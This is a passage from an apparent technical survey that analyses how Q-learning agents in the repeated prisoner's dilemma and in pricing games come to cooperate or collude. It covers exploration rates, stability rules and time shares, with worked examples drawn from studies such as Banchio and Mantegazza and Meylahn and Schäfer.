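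| After A tries defecting once more | 4.00 | 4.002 | 3.871 | 3.90 |
| After one round of mutual defection | 4.00 | 3.932 | 3.871 | 3.832 |

A earns 1 by trying defection, which raises A's value for defecting just above its value for cooperating. B cooperated in that round and earned 0, so B's value for cooperating falls below its value for defecting. Both players now defect and earn 0.1 each, so their values for defecting drop and they go back to cooperating. A's value for cooperating has not changed, because A never cooperated while B was defecting.

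The players have separate tables and experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each player's reward depends on both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. *Learned Collusion* (2023) also describes Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as alternating between phases it calls cooperative, disorganised and defective.

### The averaged equations

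To analyse the cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random learning process with its average. They let the players meet more and more often while making each update proportionally smaller. In the limit, the random fluctuations cancel out, leaving a differential equation that approximates the real process well when the learning rate is small.

Suppose both players start with the same two values, Q_C for cooperating and Q_D for defecting, and let p = ε/2 be the non-greedy probability. For general payoffs, the equations while both players prefer to cooperate are

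dQ_C/dt = α(1 − p) · [ (1 − p)R + pS + γQ_C − Q_C ]

dQ_D/dt = αp · [ (1 − p)T + pP + γQ_C − Q_D ]

The factors 1 − p and p in front of the brackets are the frequencies with which the learner takes each action. Each bracket contains the average target minus the current value. At a rest point both brackets equal zero, and solving them gives

Q_D − Q_C = (1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S).

Both terms on the right are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so Q_D would have to be larger than Q_C. That contradicts the assumption that both players prefer to cooperate, so no rest point with a strict preference for cooperation exists at any exploration rate. The same calculation for mutual defection leads to no contradiction and always yields a rest point.

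There can be another rest point on the boundary between the two regions, where Q_C = Q_D. Close to the boundary, exploratory defections push the pair out of the cooperative region, and the poor reward from mutual defection pushes it back. The pair stays on the boundary, and the two effects balance when cooperation is the greedy action for a certain share of the time. This point corresponds to the cycle in the table above. In the running example with ε = 0.1, both values settle at about 3.8, and cooperation is the greedy action about 98 per cent of the time.

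For their own game, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the boundary rest point exists only when ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 the limit is 0.67, far above the exploration rates of 0.1 or less that are usual in this literature. At ε = 0.1, any g above about 1.1 is enough. (Two sentences later in the paper reverse the inequality. The formal proposition has it the right way round.)

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed the same point in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Their condition is ε < 1 − √(c/b). Banchio and Mantegazza's game is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, plus a fixed payment of two dollars, so the two conditions are identical. The share of time for which cooperation is the greedy action is

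w = 1/2 + [1/(2(1 − ε))] · √[ (b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c) ].

With b = 2 and c = 1, the formula gives these shares:

| Exploration rate ε | Non-greedy probability | Time with cooperation as greedy action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 93.7% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 83.1% |
| 0.28 | 14% | 63.3% |
| above 0.293 | above 14.6% | no boundary rest point; the pair learns to defect |

The less the players explore, the more they cooperate, although defecting is always the better action. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased value estimates. It also depends on the starting values, since the boundary point attracts pairs that start with sufficiently optimistic values, while other pairs go to mutual defection.

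The assumption of equal starting values is a serious restriction. In the averaged equations, two players who start with the same values continue to have the same values, as in self-play with one table. When the players start with different values, Banchio and Mantegazza find that the averaged system moves chaotically, but around a similar point. Their simulated learners, which had separate tables, cooperated for roughly the share of time that the formula predicts. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulation to study players with different exploration rates.

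Wunder, Littman and Babes had worked on the same problem in 2010. They proposed a continuous-time version of ε-greedy Q-learning for several players and considered the jump in behaviour at the boundary. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, Wunder et al. then abandoned the mathematical approach and used simulations instead.

### Why the long run can look different

According to the formula, cooperation should approach 100 per cent as exploration approaches zero. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* proves a seemingly opposite result for a fixed learning rate and ε-greedy exploration: the long-run share of time spent in mutual defection approaches 100 per cent as ε approaches zero.

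The two results take their limits in a different order. Banchio and Mantegazza make the updates infinitely small while exploration stays fixed, so a chance run of unfavorable moves cannot take the pair away from the boundary. In the other proof, the size of the updates stays fixed and the time horizon is long enough for even very unlikely sequences of moves to occur. Mutual defection is then easier to enter than to leave, because exploratory moves by one player at a time can lead a pair out of cooperation, but leaving defection takes at least two exploratory moves in the same round.

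In the running example, two memoryless learners that have defected for a long time value defecting at 0.5 and cooperating at 0.4. If one of them cooperates alone, it earns 0 and its target is 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so its value for cooperating stays the same. That value rises only if the other player cooperates in the same round. At ε = 0.001, at least one player cooperates in about one round in 1,000, but both cooperate in only about one in four million.

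However, learners can take an extremely long time to reach defection. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* also simulates two firms that choose among 100 prices, and the time they need to reach the competitive equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Part of the reason is that exploration can reverse the progress towards defection that it causes. The target for any action includes the discounted value of the best action, so even a bad move looks good to a learner that expects to cooperate afterwards. In the running example, a learner that values cooperating at 4 may try defecting while its opponent also defects. The target for defecting is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.3, although permanent mutual defection is worth only 0.5. In the pricing game, exploratory moves like this keep restoring inflated values for low prices. When a price war then earns the firms less than those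 values predicted, both raise their prices again. When the simulation prevented at least one firm from trying unprofitable prices, the pair reached the competitive equilibrium in a manageable time.

How players explore matters as well as how much they explore. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) studied memoryless learners as they stop experimenting. Whether they end up cooperating or defecting depends on a closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* reports that this analysis sets the discount factor to zero, and that mutual cooperation can survive in it under softmax exploration.

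Under softmax choice, unlike ε-greedy choice, a player hardly ever tries an action valued far below the other. Suppose γ = 0 and the temperature τ is 0.05 in the running example. Two learners that have moved from defection to cooperation value cooperating at 0.8 and may still value defecting at 0.1, a gap of 0.7, so each tries defecting about once in 1.2 million rounds. Two defectors that value cooperating at 0 have a gap of only 0.1, and both try cooperating in the same round about once in 70 rounds. If the learning rate is above 0.125, one such round raises the value of cooperating above 0.1 and both players switch. At a lower learning rate, switching takes several such rounds, which is one way the learning rate can affect the outcome.

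### What happens when exploration stops

Most simulations of pricing programs reduce exploration towards zero, and the learners then keep whatever strategy they have at the end. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) object that this vanishing schedule is itself a key cause of the cooperation, and that the apparent rewards and punishments may be artefacts of the learning process. As *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* describes it, Lambin's theoretical model simplifies the schedule to two phases, one of entirely random play and one with no exploration.

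In the running example, the two-phase schedule produces permanent cooperation between learners that cannot punish. The random phase, like pre-training against a random player, brings the values to about 2.75 for defecting and 2.6 for cooperating. When exploration stops, both players defect, and the value of defecting starts to fall towards 0.5. After four rounds it is 2.58, and both players switch to cooperating. The value of cooperating then rises from 2.6 to 4, while the value of defecting stays at 2.58. Defecting once more at that point would have a target of 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, but neither player does so because exploration has stopped.

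This calculation gives the players identical values. After a real random phase, the values would differ slightly, and whether the pair ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection would depend on chance and the payoffs. Without exploration, the pair would stay in that outcome.

The objection is harder to assess for learners with memory. They may have learned their punishments early, against an opponent that was behaving mostly at random, and kept them only because the relevant states no longer occur. In the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues studied, for example, each firm makes about 250,000 random draws in total at the representative setting of β = 0.000004. That is an average of 74 draws for each of the 3,375 cells in its table, enough at α = 0.15 to remove almost every trace of the starting values. But exploration falls exponentially for both firms at once, so each firm makes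 half of its random draws while its rival is still choosing at random more than half of the time. Much of what a firm learns from these draws is therefore out of date by the end.

Slower decay gives the learners more time to correct such errors, but it also lengthens training. The working paper *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) and the later journal article mainly challenge the practical relevance of these results. The journal version concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to the firm, and notes that the competitors must be committed to the same algorithm. The quickest sessions in the pricing game took about 400,000 rounds, which is more than 45 years for a firm that changes its price once an hour. This is an objection to treating the simulations as forecasts of real markets, and it leaves open whether the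 strategies at the end of training are equilibria.

### Updating the action not taken

If stale values cause the cooperation, keeping them up to date should remove it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this in a pricing game that Banchio and Mantegazza describe in detail. Two firms without memory sold the same product at one of 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, with a cost of 2 per unit. Each firm always charged the price with the highest value. In one version, a firm updated only the value of the price it had just charged, and prices ended up above the competitive level. In the other, it updated the values of all 100 prices after every round, using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price, and prices fell to the competitive level.

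The prisoner's dilemma shows why. If a memoryless learner in the running example updates the values of both actions after every round, the target for defecting is higher than the target for cooperating, by 0.2 when the opponent has cooperated and by 0.1 when it has defected. The value of defecting must therefore eventually overtake the value of cooperating and stay above it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, a learner that updates all its actions at the same rate learns to play a dominant action (one that is best whatever the others do), provided all players keep exploring a little. In their account, low exploration matters because it makes the update rates unequal.

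Updating both actions would not necessarily remove cooperation between learners that remember the last round. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the target for defecting after CC is only 3.64, compared with 4 for cooperating, so these updates would favor continued cooperation. The experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes is therefore strong evidence about learners without memory but provides little evidence about learners that can punish.

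### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and co-authors took up the dispute in a 2023 paper on whether algorithmic collusion is "genuine or spurious". Bertrand and colleagues, including Calvano, cite it for the point that players without memory cannot learn to retaliate. On this view, cooperation counts as collusion in the strict sense only if a credible punishment deters each player from defecting.

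The distinction explains why the memoryless results don show that learners with memory fail to find a cooperative equilibrium. Coupling, the boundary rest point and the pricing experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes all concern learners that could not have found one. The firms in the 2020 pricing study did have memory, and they punished price cuts. But the distinction does not resolve Abada and Lambin's objection, which concerns such punishments, because a learner that can punish may still be cooperating for another reason.

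An experiment by Geng and colleagues tests that complaint more directly. They gave the players one round of memory in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and started them at always defect. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 and stayed there, so each player still took a non-greedy action about once in 200 rounds. Over 100 runs, the players moved to win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy is an equilibrium in their game when the discount factor γ is above 0.25, and the experiment used γ = 0.999. Because cooperation emerged while exploration continued and was a best response, it was not a mistake preserved by the end of exploration. The conditions were favourable, however, because the players collected 64 interactions between updates, which gave each a temporarily fixed opponent to learn from, and the discount factor was far above the minimum.

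### Three tests

A forced deviation can distinguish punishment from coupling only if learning is switched off. In the coupling example above, one defection by A led to a round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. Two players following win-stay, lose-shift would have produced the same sequence. If the experimenter first freezes both Q-tables, a memoryless cooperator keeps cooperating after the deviation, while a player following win-stay, lose-shift defects in the next round.

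The test should also include longer deviations. In the running example, permanent defection against the fixed memoryless cooperator is worth 5, compared with 4 for cooperating, but against win-stay, lose-shift it is worth only 3. Calvano and colleagues ran both parts of the test in their 2020 study, using one-round price cuts and a calculation of each firm's best response. Even a punishment that passes both parts may be left over from early training, and forcing a deviation cannot show where the punishment came from.

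Restarting exploration and learning tests whether the cooperation can survive new information. The frozen memoryless pair values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 2.58. Every experiment pulls the value of defecting towards 4.2, so it overtakes the value of cooperating after at most about 20 experiments, or 400 rounds at a non-greedy probability of 5 per cent. For a pair following win-stay, lose-shift, experiments pull the value of defecting after CC towards 3.64, well below 4. A player's own experiments therefore don't undermine the cooperation, though it can still break down if the opponent slips several times in quick succession.

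The average rate of cooperation is a poor measure in this test. A memoryless pair that resumes exploring at ε = 0.1 may settle into the coupling cycle and keep cooperation as the greedy action 98 per cent of the time. The experimenter has to record the Q-values, or at least how often the greedy action changes. Raising exploration until cooperation collapses would be misleading, because the players that really punish could stop cooperating first. In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift stops being an equilibrium when the probability of a non-greedy action reaches about 19 per cent, whereas the averaged equations allow coupling up to about 29 per cent.

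Pairing a learner with a new opponent tests whether its behaviour depends on the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues matched firms with new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared, which is consistent with both views. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping partners among successful pairs is even less informative, because two memoryless cooperators cooperate immediately, and so do two players that follow win-stay, lose-shift. Testing learners against a fixed opponent that always defects is more informative. With learning switched off, a memoryless cooperator keeps cooperating and earns 0 in every round. A player following win-stay, lose-shift defects in every second round, and one following grim trigger defects in every round after the first.

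## The view that learners never settle and should be judged by time shares

Freezing two learners and testing their strategies gives a fair picture of them only if they would have kept using those strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that programs in real use would not, because a pricing program has to keep exploring and learning to notice changes in its market. Eventually a run of exploratory moves changes one player's strategy, so no pair of strategies is permanent. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore judge learners by occupation time, the fraction of rounds spent in each pair, rather than by the pair they converge to. They add that the measure suits a regulator, because the harm from a high price depends on how long customers pay it.

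This argument would not apply if a firm trained its program in advance and switched learning off before use. The final strategy would then be the right thing to study. But a firm may have good reason to leave learning on. *Artificial Collusion* cites work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

### Two tables and 256 pairs of strategies

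In the model, each player has its own table, which starts with random values between S and T, and α and ε stay constant. At any moment, the two tables determine one of the 256 pairs of memory-one strategies.

The 16 Q-values and the last round's actions together contain all the information relevant to future play, while the pair of strategies omits some of it. For example, two players who both follow win-stay, lose-shift may have a gap of 0.36 between their action values after CC, while another pair following the same strategy may have a gap of only 0.01. A single slip can change the second pair's strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore treat the strategies as the visible part of a hidden process that they consider too complicated to solve exactly.

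They do prove that some pairs of strategies recur forever when α is small enough. Exploration gives every finite sequence of moves some chance of occurring, so player B might move exactly as a tit-for-tat player would for K rounds in a row, whatever its own table recommends. Player A then faces what looks like a fixed opponent. A known bound on the error of Q-learning with a constant learning rate implies that A has some chance of learning the best reply to tit-for-tat if α is small and K is large. B may meanwhile learn the best reply to whatever A appears to be playing. The chance of all this stays above a fixed positive number from any starting point, so it happens infinitely often.

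The recurring pairs are those in which each strategy is a best reply to *some* strategy, though not necessarily to its partner. In the running example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, γ = 0.8), always cooperate is the best reply to tit-for-tat when slips are rare. A pair of unconditional cooperators therefore keeps reappearing, although either would gain by defecting.

The theorem gives no useful information about how often pairs recur. Its proof requires the learning rate α to be below an explicit limit, which is less than one in 50 million for the running example at ε = 0.1, whereas the simulations use values from 0.1 to 0.2. At a learning rate that small, K is billions of rounds, and the proof's lower bound on the chance of the required sequence has billions of zeros after the decimal point. The limit is sufficient but may be far from necessary, so pairs may well recur much sooner and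 at much higher learning rates. The evidence for that comes from simulation.

### The missing proof

Recurrence doesn't guarantee stable time shares. A pair of learners could return to win-stay, lose-shift infinitely often while the fraction of time it spends there keeps drifting, or settles at a level that depends on the starting Q-values. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that for small enough α the shares always approach the same distribution, whatever the starting Q-values, but have not proved it. They suggest a proof using standard theorems and can check every condition except one, which requires, roughly, that the probabilities of future events vary smoothly with the starting Q-values. Whether this holds here is doubtful, because the rewards are fixed numbers and the only randomness is in the choice between two actions. Random noise in the rewards would probably make the problem easier.

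Zhang and Xie (2024) proved the corresponding result for a single learner in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*. With a small constant learning rate and a fixed environment, the learner's Q-values keep changing, but their distribution converges exponentially fast to a unique limit. The proof assumes that the learner's data come from a fixed rule for choosing actions. Two learners that act on their own changing Q-values break this assumption, and each also changes the other's environment. If the conjecture were false, time shares would depend on the particular run as well as on the game and the algorithm, and would be a much less appealing measure.

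### The stability rule

Meylahn and Schäfer next ask when the learners spend more time in win-stay, lose-shift than in always defect. How long a noisy system stays near a resting point depends on the size of the fluctuations and the height of the barrier they must overcome. Meylahn and Schäfer ignore the first factor, reasoning that the exploration rate is the same everywhere, and measure the barrier by the gap between the two actions' values. A strategy changes as soon as the order of these values reverses in any state, so they use the smallest gap among the four states.

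Without slips the calculation is short. For two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift, the gap after CC and after DD is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the later loss from defecting minus the immediate gain. In the running example this is 0.36. After CD and DC the gap is larger, at 0.66, so CC and DD are the weak points. For two players who always defect, the gap is P − S in every state, which is 0.1, because cooperating alone costs that much and changes nothing afterwards. Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger smallest gap when

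γ > (T − R)/(R − P) + (P − S)/(R − P).

The first term is the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium at all. The second is the extra patience that it needs to be sturdier than always defect. In the running example the two terms are 0.29 and 0.14, and the critical discount factor is 0.43. With exploration, the same comparison gives

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ( (1 − ε) · [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)] ).

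The table applies this rule to the running example. Its gaps are for unscaled rewards, but multiplying the rewards by 1 − γ, as Meylahn and Schäfer do, does not change the comparison.

| Exploration rate ε | Non-greedy probability | Smallest gap, win-stay, lose-shift (γ = 0.8) | Gap, always defect (γ = 0.8) | γ above which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | γ above which it is the more stable |
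|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.24 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 15% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

Exploration narrows the gap that protects cooperation and slightly widens the one that protects defection. From about ε = 0.24, the critical discount factor exceeds the example's value of 0.8, and learners should spend more time in always defect than in win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift remains an equilibrium until the probability of a non-greedy action reaches about 19 per cent, so at exploration rates between these two points, cooperation is an equilibrium but the rule predicts that learners will mostly defect. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated exploration rates only up to 0.2, so the crossing point for this example is an extrapolation.

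Changing the payoff S shows how this view differs from the equilibrium view. Without slips, the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium does not depend on S, but the gap for always defect does. If S falls from 0 to −0.5 in the running example, win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium for any γ above 0.29, but the critical value for stability rises from 0.43 to 1.14, which no discount factor can reach. In the donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, both terms equal c/(b − c), so cooperation needs a discount factor twice as high to dominate as to be an equilibrium.

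### Testing the rule by simulation

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 parameter settings. They fixed T = 1 and S = 0 and combined 19 values of R, 20 values of P, four discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, and three values each of α and ε (0.1, 0.15 and 0.2). They ran each setting ten times for 200 million rounds, each time from a different starting Q-table. One table had every entry set to the highest possible value, one had every entry set to the lowest, three held the exact Q-values of the three possible equilibria, and five were random.

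They tracked the time spent in five pairs in which both players used the same strategy: always defect, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift, always cooperate, and lose-shift. These pairs accounted for 90 per cent of all rounds on average at α = ε = 0.1 and 77 per cent at α = ε = 0.2. Grim trigger almost never appeared, although it is an equilibrium in much of the range. Always cooperate and lose-shift appeared mainly where R is close to T and defecting gains little.

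A setting counted as cooperative if always cooperate, lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift together took up more than half of the time spent in the five pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer scored the rule's predictions with the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual cases that were correctly predicted. Perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the same outcome every time scores at most 0.5. The rule, which has no fitted parameters, scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in different parts of the grid, with the lower scores at high discount factors. Moving the predicted boundary in either direction lowered the score.

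The rule predicts mutual cooperation less well. The definition of a cooperative setting includes lose-shift, and two players using that strategy defect together in half of their rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore also scored the rule against the actions the players took. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection occurs in more than half of the rounds, but between 0.6 and 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation does.

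The slips themselves cause part of this drop. Two players who never abandon win-stay, lose-shift cooperate with each other in 82 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.1 but in only 67 per cent at ε = 0.2, because every slip by one player brings a round of mutual defection. A pair that spends 70 per cent of its time in win-stay, lose-shift at ε = 0.2 therefore gets mutual cooperation from it in only 47 per cent of rounds. When Meylahn and Schäfer lowered the threshold to half of what a permanent win-stay, lose-shift pair would achieve, the scores rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. The remaining errors involve rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Such rounds are common near the boundary and on its cooperative side, and the two players take the losing role about equally often. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the rule marks where defection stops dominating but does not sharply predict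 full cooperation.

An experiment in *Artificial Collusion* provides a rough independent check of the stability rule. Two independent tabular learners with a discount factor of 0.95 chose between a competitive and a monopoly price, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.3679, R = 0.3375, P = 0.2229 and S = 0.1180. With fading exploration, 41 per cent of 1,000 pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift. With ε fixed at 0.1, collusion was substantially rarer. Win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium at that exploration rate, but the stability rule gives a critical discount factor of 1.56, so always defect should dominate. The result fits the rule, but the evidence is weak because the result also fits the view that cooperation depends on exploration ending, and because the discount factor lies outside the range that Meylahn and Schäfer simulated.

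### Where 200 million rounds are too few

The main simulations avoid small learning and exploration rates because the starting table can then still affect the time shares after 200 million rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer found this in a separate set of runs that varied α and ε from 0.01 to 0.2 and γ from 0.65 to 0.85, with R and P in the middle of the region where all three equilibria exist. A fairly sharp line separated the settings where the starting table still mattered from those where it did not. The exploration rate needed to remove its effect was approximately proportional to γ/α.

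Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the exploration rate learners need, and more patient learners also need more exploration. At the higher discount factors, α = ε = 0.1 is already close to the threshold. Taken literally, the rule would require ten times as much exploration at α = 0.01, or fully random play. These figures are rough, because Meylahn and Schäfer give no constant for the rule and present it only as consistent with their plots. At γ = 0.85 the threshold is less clear, because many runs switch between pairs of strategies so rarely that even their final time shares may be misleading.

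The stability rule also predicts less well at lower values of α and ε. Its macro F1 score fell from about 0.92 at α = ε = 0.1 to 0.85 at 0.05 and 0.82 at 0.025. It found only about two-thirds of the actual cases of whichever outcome it predicted less reliably. These are ordinary settings, and many experimenters explore even less by the end of training.

Slow switching also connects this view with the argument about vanishing exploration. If ε falls gradually to zero, the learners must eventually switch too seldom for the time shares to adjust, and they keep the strategies they hold at that point. An experimenter who reports those strategies as the outcome has recorded a single state of a process that would have kept changing if exploration had continued. How often that state is cooperative depends on how fast ε falls as well as on how stable the equilibria are.

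### Fluctuations, routes and timing

The most doubtful step in the derivation is ignoring differences in how much the Q-values fluctuate. Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge that these differences can remain even when exploration rates are equal, because the fluctuations also depend on the rewards.

In the running example, the same exploration rate exposes the two equilibria to shocks of different size, direction and frequency. With α = 0.1 and the Q-values that hold without slips, a slip by the opponent after CC under win-stay, lose-shift lowers the value of cooperating by 0.136, more than a third of the 0.36 gap between the values of the two actions. Under always defect, a slip by the opponent raises the value of defecting by 0.09 and almost doubles the gap of 0.1. A player that cooperates alone receives the payoff its Q-values already predict, so they don't change. The gap narrows, from 0.1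 to 0.02, only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round. At ε = 0.1, the opponent slips in one round in 20, but both players slip together in only one round in 400.

Geng and colleagues worked out a simpler case in which the fluctuations do enter the formula. Their result concerns self-play in a one-shot stag hunt, a game with R > T > P > S in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. When exploration is rare, the rates at which the learner switches are approximately

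cooperation to defection: exp[ −B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²) ]

defection to cooperation: exp[ −B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²) ]

where B is the number of interactions averaged in each update. The numerators contain the squared gaps. The denominators contain the squared spread in the rewards of the action that the learner rarely takes, which is the source of the noise. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, defection has twice the gap of cooperation (2 against 1), so a rule based on gaps alone would call it the more stable. But the exponents are −B/α for leaving cooperation and −B/(4α) for leaving defection. The learner abandons defection sooner and spends more of its time cooperating.

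This game shows that the omission can reverse a prediction, and that the rule's success in the simulations needs an explanation, which nobody has yet given. It doesn't show that the rule is wrong for the prisoner's dilemma, because it is a different game with one shared table. The formula also suggests why slow switching sets in so abruptly. The learning rate appears in the exponent, so halving it squares the typical waiting time. A switch that took a million updates would then take something like a trillion.

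The stability rule's second omission is where the learners go after they leave an equilibrium, since it compares only how hard each equilibrium is to leave. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, studied a related problem, how social conventions replace one another in models with random mistakes. A convention's long-run stability depends on how quickly play moves towards it as well as away from it, and change is faster when it can happen in small steps, with play settling temporarily at intermediate points. Q-learners can take such a route. In Bertrand and colleagues' self-play theorem, the learner moves from always defect to lose-shift, and then to win-stay, lose-shift.

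The model also has both players act and learn in the same round. Anyone who accepts that programs in use must keep exploring should probably also accept that they won't always update at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two pricing programs that change their prices at random times, with an adjustable probability that both do so together. Learners without memory, which explored at a constant rate, stopped colluding when joint updates were rare. For learners with memory, the effect depended on which prices they saw. Those that saw the rival's current price still colluded when they updated at different times, while those that saw only its average price since their own last update needed a high probability of joint updates to collude. The learners with memory explored less over time, so these results are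 not time shares in Meylahn and Schäfer's sense, but they suggest that those shares would change if the players updated at different times.

The rule also does not carry over directly to deep Q-networks, where one update can shift the gaps in all four states at once. The smallest gap may therefore be a poor guide to how soon the strategy will change.

### What a time share means over a short life

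A run of 200 million rounds would take a very long time in practice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites a study of German petrol stations where prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, the run would last almost 23,000 years. Even at one decision per second, it would take more than six years.

The learners themselves have a much shorter horizon. With γ = 0.8, everything after the 31st round carries less than 0.1 per cent of the total weight. With γ = 0.95 and the payoffs of the original pricing game, *Artificial Collusion* puts the corresponding horizon at 165 rounds. A long-run time share therefore has almost no effect on the discounted return that the learner is trained to maximise, though it may still matter to a regulator or to customers, who pay high prices for as long as they last.

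When a system runs for much less time than its learners take to switch strategies, a time share can be correct without describing any individual pair of learners. Suppose that learners leave win-stay, lose-shift once in three million rounds on average, leave always defect once in a million, and always switch from one to the other. They spend 75 per cent of their time in win-stay, lose-shift. A system that runs for 10,000 rounds has at most a 1 per cent chance of a switch, so its users will see either cooperation or defection for practically the whole run. The 75 per cent would then be the proportion of systems that cooperate, but only if their starting tables were a fair sample from the long-run distribution. Designers choose the starting values of new systems, so those values need not be such a sample.

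For a system with a short life, it makes more sense to start many pairs of learners from the tables they will really have and record the share that holds each pair of strategies at each point. *Artificial Collusion* does this for 1,000 pairs over 80,000 rounds. This method requires no conjecture about the long run, but its results again depend on starting values and exploration schedules, which the long-run measure was meant to avoid.

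## Whether exploration builds cooperation or breaks it

The three views predict different effects of exploration. If cooperation is an equilibrium that learners have to find, exploration should help them find it, until random deviations become so common that punishment no longer deters defection. If cooperation comes from poorly tested value estimates, more exploration should remove it. If learners never settle, exploration changes how long they stay in each pair of strategies, and its effect on cooperation depends on which stays it shortens most. Exploration increases cooperation in some published results and reduces it in others, partly because it has several effects at once.

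### Information, noise and accidents

Exploration gives a learner information about actions it would otherwise never take. Suppose that, in the running example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, γ = 0.8), a learner that always defects meets an opponent with a fixed win-stay, lose-shift strategy and no slips. The opponent cooperates every other round, so the learner's value for defecting after DD settles at 3. Cooperating after DD and then following win-stay, lose-shift would be worth 4, but a learner whose table holds 2 for that action never tries it without exploration. Exploration corrects the error over many trials, because at α = 0.1 each trial moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to its target.

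In this case, information leads the learner to cooperate because the opponent punishes defection, but against a player without memory it leads the learner to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza showed, however, that pairs of memoryless players may need far more exploration than usual before they learn to defect.

Exploration also makes each player a noisier opponent, which can change the best reply. Suppose two players who follow grim trigger have fallen into mutual defection. A player who cooperates alone loses 0.1, but if the other happens to cooperate in the same round, both return to mutual cooperation, which is worth about 3.3, compared with 0.7 for mutual defection. At a non-greedy probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss and gain almost balance. Above roughly 5.2 per cent, grim trigger is no longer a best reply to itself, whereas win-stay, lose-shift remains one up to about 19 per cent.

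Geng and colleagues find the same contrast in the repeated donation game, where grim trigger is unstable at high discount factors even when exploration is rare. This may be one reason grim trigger almost never appeared in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations. Noise also weakens win-stay, lose-shift, which raises the discount factor at which it becomes more stable than always defect.

Finally, a run of non-greedy actions can push a pair out of its current strategies. At α = 0.1, three non-greedy actions by the opponent on successive visits to CC are enough to end win-stay, lose-shift. Ending always defect requires both players to take non-greedy actions together on two nearby visits to DD. If the probability of a non-greedy action rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the first sequence becomes 125 times as likely and the second 625 times. By this rough count, more exploration shortens spells of both cooperation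 and defection, but it shortens spells of defection more. The count leaves out the effect of noise on the Q-values, which works against cooperation.

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, an earlier version of *Learned Collusion*, measured both sides of this trade-off for two independent learners without memory. The payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5. Each of the 90 runs per setting started with a slight preference for defection and lasted 10,000 rounds. These are the results for α = 0.5:

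| Exploration rate ε | Non-greedy probability | Chance of leaving mutual defection | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.25% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 27% | 11% |
| 0.075 | 3.75% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 7.5% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 100% | 7% |

Every pair leaves mutual defection once ε reaches 0.15, but the pairs cooperate less than at 0.075 because exploratory moves end cooperation as well as start it. The learning rate matters as much as exploration. At α = 0.1, no pair leaves mutual defection at any of these exploration rates.

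### A population with one network

Weng and Lee report the clearest case of exploration destroying cooperation, in a population of 900 agents with one shared network. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. A parameter D, which they call payoff harshness, sets both the extra reward for exploiting a cooperator (T = 1 + D) and the loss from being exploited (S = −D). They varied D from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent's reward was its average payoff against four neighbours, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. In a two-player game with these payoffs and no slips, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium whenever γ exceeds D. Here γ is well above every D tested, so the incentives can support cooperation.

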